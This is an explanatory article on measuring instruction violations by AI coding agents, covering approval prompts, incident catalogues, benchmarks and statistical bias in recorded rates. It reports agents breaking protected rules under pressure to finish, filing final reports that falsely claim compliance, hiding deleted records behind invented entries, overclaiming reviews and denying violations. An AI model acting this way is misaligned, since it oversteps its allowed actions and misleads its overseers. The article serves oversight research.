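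Even attentive users may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

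People pay more attention when an agent presents something they can judge. Claude Code can draw up a plan and ask for approval before it starts, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. In Baumann and colleagues' logs, submitting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before the user stepped in for 14.7% of interrupted turns. A user is therefore much more likely to catch "then push to main" in a plan than in a long series of individual commands.

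*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more. They seem to have moved from checking each action to watching the work as a whole. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it makes them more likely to notice violations that visibly disrupt the work than those that leave it looking fine.

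Some harm appears only after the session ends. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. If a colleague looked for one of those branches three weeks later, they might not know that an agent was involved, and the session log would show that the user got what they asked for and didn't complain. Security weaknesses can stay hidden even longer because they cause no trouble until someone exploits them.

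Finally, users who notice a violation often fix it themselves without telling the agent. Tang and colleagues could count a developer as taking over only if the developer mentioned it. They counted takeovers in 5.52% of resolved episodes overall, but in 13.33% of those where the agent had done more than the developer asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to reverse. The number of developers who clicked it without saying so is unknown. It could be large, since in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, users deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote before committing the rest. Most of those deletions surely had nothing to do with a broken rule, but users could make any of them without explaining why to the agent.

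### Who catches the failures that someone catches

A team that can't count the failures it missed can still record whether a person or an automatic check caught the others. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) is a self-published field report from Takase, a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that runs about a dozen agents for jobs such as maintaining its website and dealing with customers. The firm had AI models search about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 for failures that either had caught. The models found roughly 1,900, of which 57–63% had needed a person to catch them.

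The report gives more detail on one kind of failure, in which an agent laboriously worked out something the firm had already settled. The human caught 14 of the 19 cases, and automatic checks caught the other 5. Written rules telling the agents to start by searching existing material caught none.

Takase describes the human share of caught failures as a system's "real autonomy level". That reading is doubtful. Suppose the owner catches 60 failures in a month and automatic checks catch 40, so the human share is 60%. If the owner is on holiday the next month and catches nothing, the share falls to zero and the system looks fully autonomous, even though 60 failures go uncaught. If the owner stays and the firm adds an automatic check that catches 50 previously missed failures, the share falls to 40%, although the owner still catches 60.

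The share also doesn't measure what fraction of all failures the owner catches, because uncaught failures are missing from the denominator. If the agents had repeated settled work another 40 times without anyone noticing, the owner would have caught 14 of 59 cases (24%) rather than 14 of 19 (74%). Takase acknowledges this and makes no claim about uncaught failures.

The comparison between the human, the checks and the written rules has a further flaw, which the firm explains in a correction added after publication. It had found the 19 cases by searching the human's messages for language that sounded like a correction. When a written rule works, the human has nothing to correct, so this search could not have found any of the rules' successes. An automatic check, by contrast, leaves a log entry each time it blocks something. Takase has since recorded cases in which the written rules worked.

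The same selection may affect the report's main finding. In about 91% of the caught failures, the agent already had the relevant rule in its context window, and in fewer than 3%, no rule was loaded. The firm concludes that writing more rules would seldom help. It may be right, but people and AI models recognise a failure more easily when a rule describes it, so failures that no rule covers could be common and still rarely turn up in such a search. Also, only 44% of the labels were fully supported by the evidence quoted for them. The numbers come from one small firm and can't be transferred to others. The report is most valuable for its correction, which applies to any team that searches its own logs for successes and failures.

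### Public reports of misbehaving agents

A violation enters a public catalogue of incidents only if the user notices it, thinks it remarkable and shares it publicly. The best-known catalogue is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, and it looked for real cases because laboratory tests can provoke behaviour that may never occur in ordinary use. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that the study found nearly 700 cases and mentions agents that deleted emails and files without permission.

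The centre now runs a continuing count of incidents, the Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the British government's AI Security Institute. The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 when the newspaper Eastern Eye reported on it. It relies on posts on the social network X, and software developers wrote most of this year's posts. The observatory says its figures are probably too low.

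Public catalogues certainly undercount broken instructions. Tang and colleagues found about 6,200 episodes with a broken constraint in 20,574 sessions, almost four times as many as the observatory collected from users around the world over several months. Most of those episodes were too trivial to post about. People post when an agent deletes a database, but not when it sends an unwanted confirmation message, so the catalogues make violations look rarer and more dramatic than they are.

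METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 entries, 25 of which involve both overreach and deception. Lists like this are good evidence that the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but their length depends heavily on who compiled them and how, including what they counted as an incident.

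Trends in these counts get more attention than the totals. When the study of nearly 700 cases came out in March, the news site Common Dreams wrote that chatbots were lying and disobeying commands nearly five times as often as in October. But the study counted users' reports, and their number can rise for several reasons. The table below uses invented numbers to show three ways the count could go from 100 in October to 500 in March.

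| | Tasks given to agents | Tasks with a serious violation | Violations noticed | Noticed violations posted | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 10 million | 0.1% | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| March, agents behave worse | 10 million | 0.5% | 20% | 5% | 500 |
| March, more use and more posting | 25 million | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 500 |
| March, agents behave better | 40 million | 0.05% | 25% | 10% | 500 |

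In the last row, reports rise fivefold even though the violation rate halves. The headline fits only the row in which agents behave worse. All three March rows do contain more violations than October (50,000, 25,000 and 20,000, against 10,000), which matters to anyone concerned with total harm. But a fivefold rise in reports doesn't guarantee that violations increased, since users could instead have become five times as willing to post.

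Use of agents has grown quickly in 2026, and users have given them larger tasks, so part of the rise very likely reflects more opportunities for violations. Publicity probably contributed too, because someone who has read about scheming agents is more likely to recognise an odd deletion as an example and post it. The observatory later recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), another AI-generated entry. Growth in use alone can hardly explain that jump. Worse behaviour could, and so could a single widely shared story that prompted other users to come forward. To separate the two, the observatory would need to know how many tasks the people who post on X give their agents and how many violations they see but never mention, and public posts don't include this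 information.

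## Whether agents report their own violations, and how supervision changes behaviour

People who don't read the trace usually learn what an agent did from its final report, the message it writes when it stops work. If agents reliably admitted their violations in these reports, a team could count violations much more quickly than by reading traces. Researchers can test whether agents do so in an artificial workplace, where software records each change the agent makes.

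### Final reports after known violations

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in seven fictional organisations, including a payments company and a university, each with staff, internal documents and office software. In each of the 97 scenarios, a user gives the agent an ordinary assignment and leaves. The agent can't finish the assignment without touching something that a rule protects, such as an insurance claim on hold for a fraud review or mailboxes that the company must keep for a lawsuit. Nobody is available to give permission, so the agent must either stop short and report back or break the rule.

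The rule appeared either in an internal document that the assignment pointed to or in the user's message. The researchers also ran each task with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

After each run, a program checked the tools' logs and the state of the server, ignoring everything the agent wrote, and counted a violation if the protected item had changed. Across 12 open models (models that anyone can download and run), agents with persistence broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it was in a document and 8.5% when the user had stated it. Without persistence, the rates were 32.2% and 4.7%. The experiment didn't test standing instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md, which fall between these two cases because the software loads them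 automatically but the user doesn't repeat them with the task.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as an LLM judge, then sorted the final reports that followed 178 of the violations.

| What the agent wrote in its final report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim that it had complied | 60 | 34% |
| A description of the action, without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| An admission of the violation, with a justification | 43 | 24% |
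| A plain admission of the violation | 24 | 13% |
| Nothing about the violation | 2 | 1% |

The agents admitted 67 of the 178 violations, or 38%. In another 49, they described what they had done without saying that it broke a rule, and a reader who knew the rules well might recognise some of these as violations. In one run, the model Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had only one. It wrote in its reasoning that an alternative payment method was meant only for payments a bank had returned. It used that method anyway and reported that it had proceeded "as per the documentation", so only someone who knew the payment procedure would have seen a problem.

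In one of the more serious cases of false reporting, another model, gpt-oss-120b, published a status update without the required sign-off, which emailed it to 6,412 subscribers. In its final report, the model listed the update as a draft awaiting approval.

An agent that falsely reports compliance may believe its report because it doesn't realise it broke a rule. In 37 of the 178 violations, the agent had run the damaging command as a test or by mistake, and in others it had misidentified the protected item. A count based on agents' reports misses the violation whether the false report is a lie or an honest mistake.

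Models differed widely in how often they falsely reported compliance. Google's Gemma 4 26B did so in 12 of its 20 judged violations, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did, but they had only ten and five judged violations, respectively. Zero out of five is consistent with a true rate as high as 52%.

Models with more violations tended to admit a smaller share of them. The six models that broke the most rules admitted 24 of their 119 judged violations (20%), and the other six admitted 43 of 59 (73%). Ranking models by their own reports could therefore reverse their order. With persistence, Gemma 4 26B broke document rules in 155 of 194 runs and Qwen 3.8 27B in 13. In the judged sample, Gemma admitted 1 violation in 20 and Qwen 9 in 10. If those shares held for all their document-rule violations, counting admissions would give about 8 for Gemma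 and 12 for Qwen. Qwen would look less obedient, although Gemma broke document rules about 12 times as often.

That calculation extrapolates from a sample that covers only tasks on which a model broke the rule with persistence and complied without it. Of the 1,016 document-rule violations with persistence, 316 met this condition. In the other 700, the same model also broke the rule without the added pressure, and the judge classified none of those reports. Agents that broke the rule without pressure may have been less likely to think they had something to admit.

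The sample also included at most ten violations per model for each rule position, regardless of how many the model had committed, so models that committed fewer violations count too much. Weighting each model by its number of document-rule violations lowers the share of admissions from 38% to about 24%.

The judge sorts reports fairly reliably. When it labelled 21 runs a second time, it put 18 of the final reports in the same category, though this tests only its consistency. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested a similar judge against 60 known labels and found 91% precision and 87% recall. Its rubric had to be specific about timing. If an agent acted first and got approval afterwards, a report that it "had authorisation" is false, but a report that it acted and then asked is candid. A figure such as 12 out of 20 could easily be off by one or two, but judging errors that small can't explain the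 gap between the best and worst models.

### Reports of work the agent skipped

*Unfinished-Bench* tests prohibitions, but agents' reports on required tasks seem no more reliable. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. These agents were also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted, so a user who trusted the report would have had little reason to check the work that most needed checking.

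Agents can also exaggerate what a real check showed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested whether a software plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program the plugin normally connects to. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. An accurate report would have given the test result and mentioned the stand-in.

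Suppose this user had a standing instruction to test every fix before calling it finished. The trace would contain a test, and the agent's summary would truthfully mention it. But the summary left out what the test covered, which a reader would need to know to decide whether the agent had complied.

### Why agents mention a rule and then omit the violation

A much more reassuring figure comes from Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose among five suppliers of printer toner. The assistant's instructions included a note from the legal department about a regulation that favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much and delivered more slowly. A trial was noncompliant if the assistant recommended an uncertified supplier. (Some versions of the note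 described the regulation as optional, so not every noncompliant choice broke an instruction.)

The assistants mentioned the rule in 96.0% of 6,743 noncompliant trials. In the other 4.0%, they justified their choice only by price, quality or delivery.

This seems to conflict with the false reports in *Unfinished-Bench*, but the two studies examined different kinds of text. Okamoto and colleagues use "stated reasoning" to mean the chat message in which the assistant recommends a supplier. An employee reads this message before any purchase, and the assistant has to explain its choice, so the rule naturally comes up. A final report follows a long series of actions, and the agent has to decide which of them to mention.

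The studies also differ in what they count as an admission. Okamoto and colleagues counted any mention of the rule, even in passing, while *Unfinished-Bench* counted a report only if it called the action a violation.

The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* usually knew about the rule as well. In 87 of 98 judged violations of document rules, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Someone who reads the reasoning will therefore often find the rule and the agent's excuse for breaking it. But users normally see only the final report, which often leaves out the violation, and perhaps a list of actions.

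The 4.0% also depends on whether the employee raised the subject. In many trials, the employee added a message pressing for a cheaper or faster supplier, and seven of the nine standard messages mentioned the certificate, the regulation or audits. With these messages and no additional order to obey the law, the models were silent in 0% to 5% of their noncompliant trials. In the basic trials, which had no such message, they were silent in between 7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27% (Qwen 3.5 Flash) of noncompliant trials. The basic trials are more like the situation of an agent whose user never mentions a rule.

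The models that broke the rule most were not consistently the least open about it, unlike in *Unfinished-Bench*. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the second-highest overall compliance in the study, at 81.9%, but was silent in 6.6% of its noncompliant trials. Llama 4 Maverick complied less often (71.6%) but was silent in only 1.6% of its noncompliant trials, the lowest share of any model. A team that wants to rely on an agent's reports would need to test how openly that particular model reports its violations.

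An agent's denial that it broke a rule is weak evidence unless someone checks the trace. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its coding agents had made a change that broke a rule and then denied it when the user asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. One case can't show how common such denials are.

### How the user's engagement changes the violation rate

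A user's questions can also affect whether the agent breaks the rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested this with three tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. The tasks were to shrink an archive that was too large because of records under a legal hold, to release software that the release manager had not approved, and to send a partner a list that included customers whom the privacy policy excluded.

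Some runs had no user. In others, a scripted user replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop, but never mentioned the rule. All conditions except the first in the table included the same pressure to finish as *Unfinished-Bench*.

| User | Reply | Violations, three open models | Violations, one commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without added pressure | None | 38.9% | 0.0% |
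| None | None | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent | A note that the user had not responded | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting | Told the agent to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating | Expressed trust and told the agent to keep going | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning | Asked whether the agent was confident in its last step, and why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Each percentage is based on 144 runs for the open models combined and 48 for the commercial model, GPT-5.6-Luna. A program identified violations by checking the final state of the files and systems. The check had to be thorough because one agent deleted protected records and then added invented entries to the index, so a quick check there would have found nothing missing.

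Among the open models, the gap of nearly 24 percentage points in violation rates between the delegating and questioning users is too large to be explained by chance. An agent may reconsider when asked for its reasons, and may take an expression of trust as permission. But the effect depended heavily on the task. When the archive was too large, the violation rate was 66.7% with the delegating user and 20.8% with the questioning one. For the customer list, it was 33.3% with both.

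Lee and colleagues conclude more broadly that violations stay high whenever the user asks nothing. The evidence for this is weaker. The violation rate was 47.2% with a silent user and 41.7% with a questioning one, a difference that could easily be chance. With no user it was 68.8%, more than 21 points higher than with a silent user, who contributed nothing. The runs with a user also paused at each checkpoint and held the agent's first change to a file or database for sign-off, although the sign-off didn't prevent violations. These pauses may account for much of the difference between 68.8% and 41.7%.

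Okamoto and colleagues found a similar effect in the purchasing experiment when an employee asked the assistant to double-check its recommendation. Assistants that had chosen a certified supplier kept that choice 80–100% of the time, and many of the others switched to one. Kimi K2.5 switched in 62% of these cases when the regulation carried a small fine, but in only 20% if the employee had earlier complained about a tight budget. A neutral question can therefore prevent a violation, but it is less effective after the user has given the agent a reason to break the rule.

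Even keeping records can change an agent's behaviour. Lee and colleagues told agents working without a user to keep running notes on what they were doing and the basis for each decision. Across the commercial model and two of the open ones, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%. The commercial model's rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, but gpt-oss-20b's stayed at 54.2%, even though it wrote the notes in every run. A team that asks for such notes only to make violations easier to count may therefore lower the rate it is trying to measure.

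Supervision can change both the number of violations and the chance that someone detects them. A user who asks the agent for reasons may prevent some violations and can more easily notice the rest, while a user who approves by habit may do neither. A violation rate from closely supervised sessions therefore can't substitute for the rate when the same agent works alone, and anyone who publishes a rate should say how closely people supervised the agent.

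### From built conflicts to ordinary work

None of these percentages estimates how often deployed agents break rules. Both studies by Lee and colleagues used only tasks in which the assignment conflicted with a rule, and in most ordinary work an agent can finish the job and follow its instructions. If such conflicts arise in 2% of a team's tasks, and the agent breaks the rule in 43.6% of them, conflicts cause violations in about 0.9% of all tasks. If they arise in 10% of tasks, the figure is 4.4%. The experiments don't measure how common conflicts are in practice, and agents also break rules that don't conflict with their assignment, because they forget or misread them.

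The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* also could not ask for permission. Many deployed agents can ask, and some presumably would. The users in the engagement experiment were scripts with no information about the task. A real user who asks why the agent wants to delete a record may know about the legal hold, but may also get tired of asking.

The choice of model matters even more. With persistence, violations of document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and very few of the 12 models were close to the average of 43.6%. All 12 were open models, and the single commercial model in the engagement experiment broke rules far less often than the open ones in every condition. Comparisons within an experiment, where the same agent does the same task under different conditions, are more likely to apply to real work than the rates themselves.

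The share of violations that agents admit may not carry over to ordinary work either. In these scenarios the agent had nearly always seen the rule shortly before breaking it, so it could admit the violation. An agent that has lost track of an instruction about commit messages after several hours of work won't know it broke the rule, so its final report will omit the violation even if the agent is honest. If many violations in ordinary work are of this kind, reports will reveal a smaller share of them than they did in the experiments.

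## Which way unnoticed violations bias the figures

A count of noticed violations is usually a minimum for the true total, because users miss some violations and rarely report ones that didn't happen. But unnoticed violations can bias a comparison between two agents or two months in either direction.

### The recorded rate

Let v be the true violation rate, the share of opportunities on which the agent broke the rule, and let d be the noticing probability. Let f be the chance that someone records a violation on an occasion when none happened, perhaps because they forgot that they had approved a push. The recorded rate r, which is the number of recorded violations divided by the number of opportunities, is then on average

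r = v d + (1 − v) f

The first term covers real violations that people recorded, and the second covers false records. Here d is the sensitivity of human-triggered detection, and f is 1 minus its specificity.

With 100,000 opportunities, v = 2%, d = 30% and f = 0.1%, the agent commits 2,000 violations, and people record 600 of them. They also wrongly record violations on 98 of the 98,000 occasions when the agent complied. The recorded rate is 0.7%, about a third of the true rate.

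When a violation is rarer, the recorded rate can be too high instead of too low. If v is 0.2%, f is 0.5%, and people still notice 30% of violations, they record 60 of the 200 real violations and add 499 false ones. The recorded rate is 0.56%, nearly three times the true rate, and about nine in ten recorded violations are false.

The recorded rate is too high when false records outnumber missed violations, which happens when v is below f ÷ (1 − d + f). If d is 30% and f is 0.5%, that threshold is about 0.7%. Overcounting is therefore mainly a risk when violations are rare, because there are then many compliant occasions that someone could mistakenly record as violations.

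f depends mostly on what a team records as a violation. If the team records every user objection, it will wrongly record a violation whenever a user objects only because they changed their mind.

The two errors can also nearly cancel. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by care and not by the illness. The published error rates imply that about 8.2% of the patients had suffered one. Staff reports, complaints or legal claims existed for 348 patients, or 6.5%, which looks like a mild undercount. But only about 16 of the 348 had a report that concerned the adverse event. The other reports weren't mistaken, since these systems also collect near misses and general grievances. Still, anyone who used the reports to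 count adverse events would have got nearly the right total, even though almost all the patients counted were the wrong ones.

### Comparisons and trends

Agent A breaks a rule on 10% of opportunities, and its users notice half of the violations. Agent B breaks it on 15%, and its users notice a fifth. If there are no false records, the recorded rates are 5% for A and 3% for B, so B looks better even though it breaks the rule more often.

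The same two agents can also produce the opposite error. If users notice 30% of A's violations and 60% of B's, the recorded rates are 3% and 9%. B then appears to violate instructions three times as often as A, when it really does so one and a half times as often. If no violations are recorded falsely, the ratio of the recorded rates equals the ratio of the true rates multiplied by the ratio of the noticing probabilities, so the comparison is fair only if users notice the same share of both agents' violations.

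Violations by one agent are often easier to notice than violations by another. One agent may work in an editor, where the user sees each change, while the other works at the command line. One may admit its violations in its final report while the other claims to have complied. The candid agent then gets a worse record partly because of its candor, which its users should want.

Even if people notice both agents' violations equally well, false records make the difference between the agents look smaller. If d is 30% and f is 0.5%, agents with true violation rates of 0.2% and 0.4% have recorded rates of 0.56% and 0.62%. A manager would probably conclude that the agents perform equally well, although one breaks the rule twice as often.

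The same arithmetic applies to one agent over time. Here its behaviour stays constant while its users pay less and less attention.

| Quarter | True rate | Noticing probability | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Third | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |

If the recorded rate halves because a team is checking less, the team may conclude that the agent has improved and check even less, which would lower the next figure further. After a bad incident, people look harder, and the recorded rate can rise even though the agent behaves as before. Falling attention could explain part of the decline in the complaint rate in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

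### When supervision changes both rates

In these examples, the agent's behaviour did not depend on whether anyone was watching. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, agents under pressure to finish broke a rule in 41.7% of runs with a questioning user and 65.3% with a user who expressed trust and told them to continue. The calculation below treats these as the rates for watched and unwatched work, with half the opportunities in each. It assumes that people notice 80% of violations in watched work and 10% in unwatched work. (The trusting user was in fact present, and both rates are much too high for ordinary work.)

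| | Opportunities | Violations | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | 5,000 | 2,085 | 1,668 |
| Unwatched | 5,000 | 3,265 | 327 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,350 | 1,995 |

The true violation rate is 53.5%, but the recorded rate is about 20%. Supervised work accounts for 39% of all violations but 84% of the recorded ones, so the records mostly show how the agent behaves under supervision.

Dividing the recorded rate by the average noticing probability (45%) raises the estimate to about 44%, which is still more than nine points too low. The average gives watched and unwatched opportunities equal weight, but more of the violations happen in unwatched work, where people notice few of them. People noticed 37% of all violations (1,995 of 5,350). Dividing by that share would give the right answer, but the team can't calculate the share without knowing how many violations it missed.

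In general, and again ignoring false records,

r = (average v) × (average d) + covariance of v and d

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is negative when people notice a smaller share of violations where the agent commits them more often, as in this example. Multiplying 53.5% by 45% gives 24.1%, and the covariance lowers that by 4.1 percentage points. The covariance would have been positive if the team had concentrated its supervision on the work most prone to violations. If people had noticed 80% of violations where the rate was 65.3% and 10% where it was 41.7%, the same correction would have given 63%, which is too high.

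A safer method is to correct the rates for watched and unwatched work separately and then combine them. Dividing the recorded rates of 33.4% and 6.5% by the shares of violations that people noticed, 80% and 10%, recovers the original 41.7% and 65.3%. The team has to know which sessions someone watched, and the unwatched estimate depends heavily on the share of violations noticed, which is small and hard to measure. If the team assumed that this share was 20% when it was really 10%, it would estimate a rate of 33% for unwatched work instead of 65.3%.

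Reducing supervision has an especially misleading effect on trends. With the same assumptions, the two rates move in opposite directions.

| Share of work watched | True rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 19.9% |
| 20% | 60.6% | 11.9% |

If a company stops checking its agents' work, it could record fewer violations even while the agents break more rules. It could then cite the lower count as proof that it was right to stop checking.

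### Which violations people record

People notice some kinds of violation much more easily than others, so each kind's share of the recorded violations differs from its true share. In this invented example, a team's agents commit 1,000 violations of three kinds.

| Violation | Number | Noticing probability | Recorded | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed without running the tests | 700 | 5% | 35 | 70% | 27% |
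| Pushed to main without approval | 250 | 20% | 50 | 25% | 38% |
| Deleted a user's work | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5% | 35% |

Deletions make up 5% of all violations but 35% of recorded ones. If the team prevented every deletion, the recorded count would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

The record is still a much better guide to total damage than to compliance. If a deletion loses ten hours of work, an unapproved push one hour and a skipped test run half an hour, the 130 recorded violations account for about 518 of the 1,100 hours lost. The team has then recorded only 13% of its violations but 47% of the lost hours. However, the record would overstate the time lost to an average violation, which is about 4 hours among recorded cases but 1.1 hours overall.

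This works only because the costly violations in the example are also conspicuous, which security weaknesses often aren't.

Hospital studies are a warning against relying on reports, because staff reported few of the adverse events that reviewers found. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) used several methods to find 393 adverse events in 795 patient records from three US hospitals with strong safety programmes. Chart review detected 354 of them, and staff reports detected 4. The staff reports included none of the 22 events that required life-saving treatment or contributed to a death. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) found that 17 of 271 events (6.3%) at a Swedish hospital were in the voluntary reporting system.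 In the Dutch study, staff had reported 10 of 498 (2.0%). Charts also omit some harm, so the true shares are probably lower.

Hospital incident reporting is only partly comparable to user complaints about agents. Many adverse events break no rule, and a nurse who reports one may be reporting a colleague, whereas a user who complains about an agent has little to fear and only has to type a sentence. Users may therefore report a larger share. But one cause of under-reporting probably applies to both. The US health department's inspector general found in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospital reports captured only 14% of harm events among a national sample of older and disabled patients. Hospital administrators said that staff had not considered 61% of all the events reportable. Users who regard a skipped test run as normal agent behaviour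 will not report it either, however easy reporting is.

### How hard someone looked

The two documentation audits that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi ran on 14 October added 35 stale documentation failures to his six-week ledger. With them, stale documentation is the largest category, at 48 of 118 failures (41%). Without them, it accounts for 13 of 83 (16%) and falls behind wrong facts stated by an agent (20) and failures of the agent software or its provider (14).

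It is hard to say which ranking is closer to the truth. For the first, he searched intensively for one kind of failure and counted the others only when he happened to notice them. The second leaves out real failures because he found them by searching. If he had spent the day auditing for wrong facts instead, wrong facts might well have led the list by a wide margin.

The audit also distorts the timing. The documents had gone out of date before 14 October, some probably weeks before, but the ledger dates each failure by when someone first saw it, so a weekly chart shows a spike in the week of the search. Such a record should include how each violation was found, when it was found and, where the trace allows, when it happened. Violations found in ordinary work can then be reported separately from those found in audits. Running an audit of the same size every month would also make the months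 more comparable than running occasional large audits.

National statistics can also change because people search more widely. HHS OIG's later report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), put the share of missed events at about half, down from 86% in 2012. The 2012 figure covered incident reports, while the later one also covered other surveillance systems. Of the events that hospitals captured, record review flagged 54% and real-time patient monitoring 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The wider search could account for much of the drop, though hospitals may well have improved too, which is how the trade news site TechTarget interpreted it.

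### Reporting a range when the noticing probability is unknown

Most teams don't know their noticing probability. They can still calculate what the true rate would be for each plausible value, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. Solving the recorded-rate formula for v gives

v = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Suppose a team's agents had 10,000 opportunities to break the push rule, and the team's ledger has 60 entries, so r is 0.6%. The table gives the estimated true rate for several combinations of d and f.

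| Noticing probability | f = 0 | f = 0.1% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.0% | 10.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The team can find out which column applies by checking its 60 entries against the traces. If 50 are real violations and 10 are not, f is about 0.1%. The 50 real violations also mean that the agents' violation rate across these 10,000 opportunities is at least 0.5%.

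Choosing the row is harder, because the ledger can't be used to estimate d. Evidence from elsewhere can only suggest a range. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Hospital staff reported between 1% and 14% of harm. People who supervise closely may notice half of all violations or more. For a team with mixed supervision, a range of 5% to 50% for d is defensible, and it puts the true rate between about 1% and 10%. The team should publish that range and the assumption behind it rather than a midpoint, which would look more precise than the evidence allows.

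The estimate is most sensitive to d at the low end of the range. Raising d from 5% to 10% halves the estimate, a drop of about five percentage points, while raising d from 50% to 80% lowers the estimate by less than half a point. Where supervision varies a lot, the team should also choose separate ranges for watched and unwatched work, since using a single d would bring back the averaging error described above.

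A wide range of estimates can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose the team would let the agent work unsupervised only if it broke the rule on less than 2% of opportunities. The estimate meets that limit if people notice more than about 25% of violations, so the team only has to judge whether they do. Without a convincing argument that they do, the ledger doesn't support removing supervision.

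The same approach works for trends and comparisons. If the rate of genuine entries falls from 0.5% to 0.3% between two quarters, a drop from 20% to 12% in the share of violations people notice would explain the whole change. Such a drop is plausible if the team turned off approval prompts in between, and less plausible if its supervision didn't change. If agents A and B have recorded rates of 5% and 3%, B violates its instructions less often than A unless people are more than 1.67 times as likely to notice a violation by A as one by B.

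Statistical error adds to this uncertainty but is usually smaller. With 50 genuine entries and a noticing probability fixed at 20%, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.9% to 3.3%, if the violations are independent. Another year of entries would narrow that interval but not the range from 1% to 10%. To narrow that range, someone has to examine a random sample of traces that nobody complained about.

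## Counting recurrences after a correction

Counting recurrences helps show whether a correction worked. A recurrence is a further violation of the same kind after someone corrected the agent or put a fix in place. Teams usually count recurrences from the same records they use to count violations, so the count has the same gaps. The count also depends on several choices that a plain violation rate doesn't require.

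### What a recurrence count needs

Suppose a user adds "Never push to main without my approval" to a project file on 1 June. The table shows what the user has to settle before counting recurrences. (The numbers are invented.)

| What to settle | Example | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Which violations are of the same kind | Any unapproved push to main in this project | A narrow definition misses repeats, and a broad one finds them everywhere |
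| The date of the fix | 1 June | Violations from before the fix count as recurrences |
| The opportunities since the fix | 80 pushes to main | A quiet month looks like obedience |
| The length of follow-up | Three months | Recent fixes look better because they had little time to fail |
| A rate without the fix | 12% of pushes in similar projects that lack the rule | Nobody can tell whether the fix made a difference |

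At a rate of 12%, about ten of 80 pushes would be unapproved. If the records contain four unapproved pushes, the rate is 5%, and the rule has probably helped.

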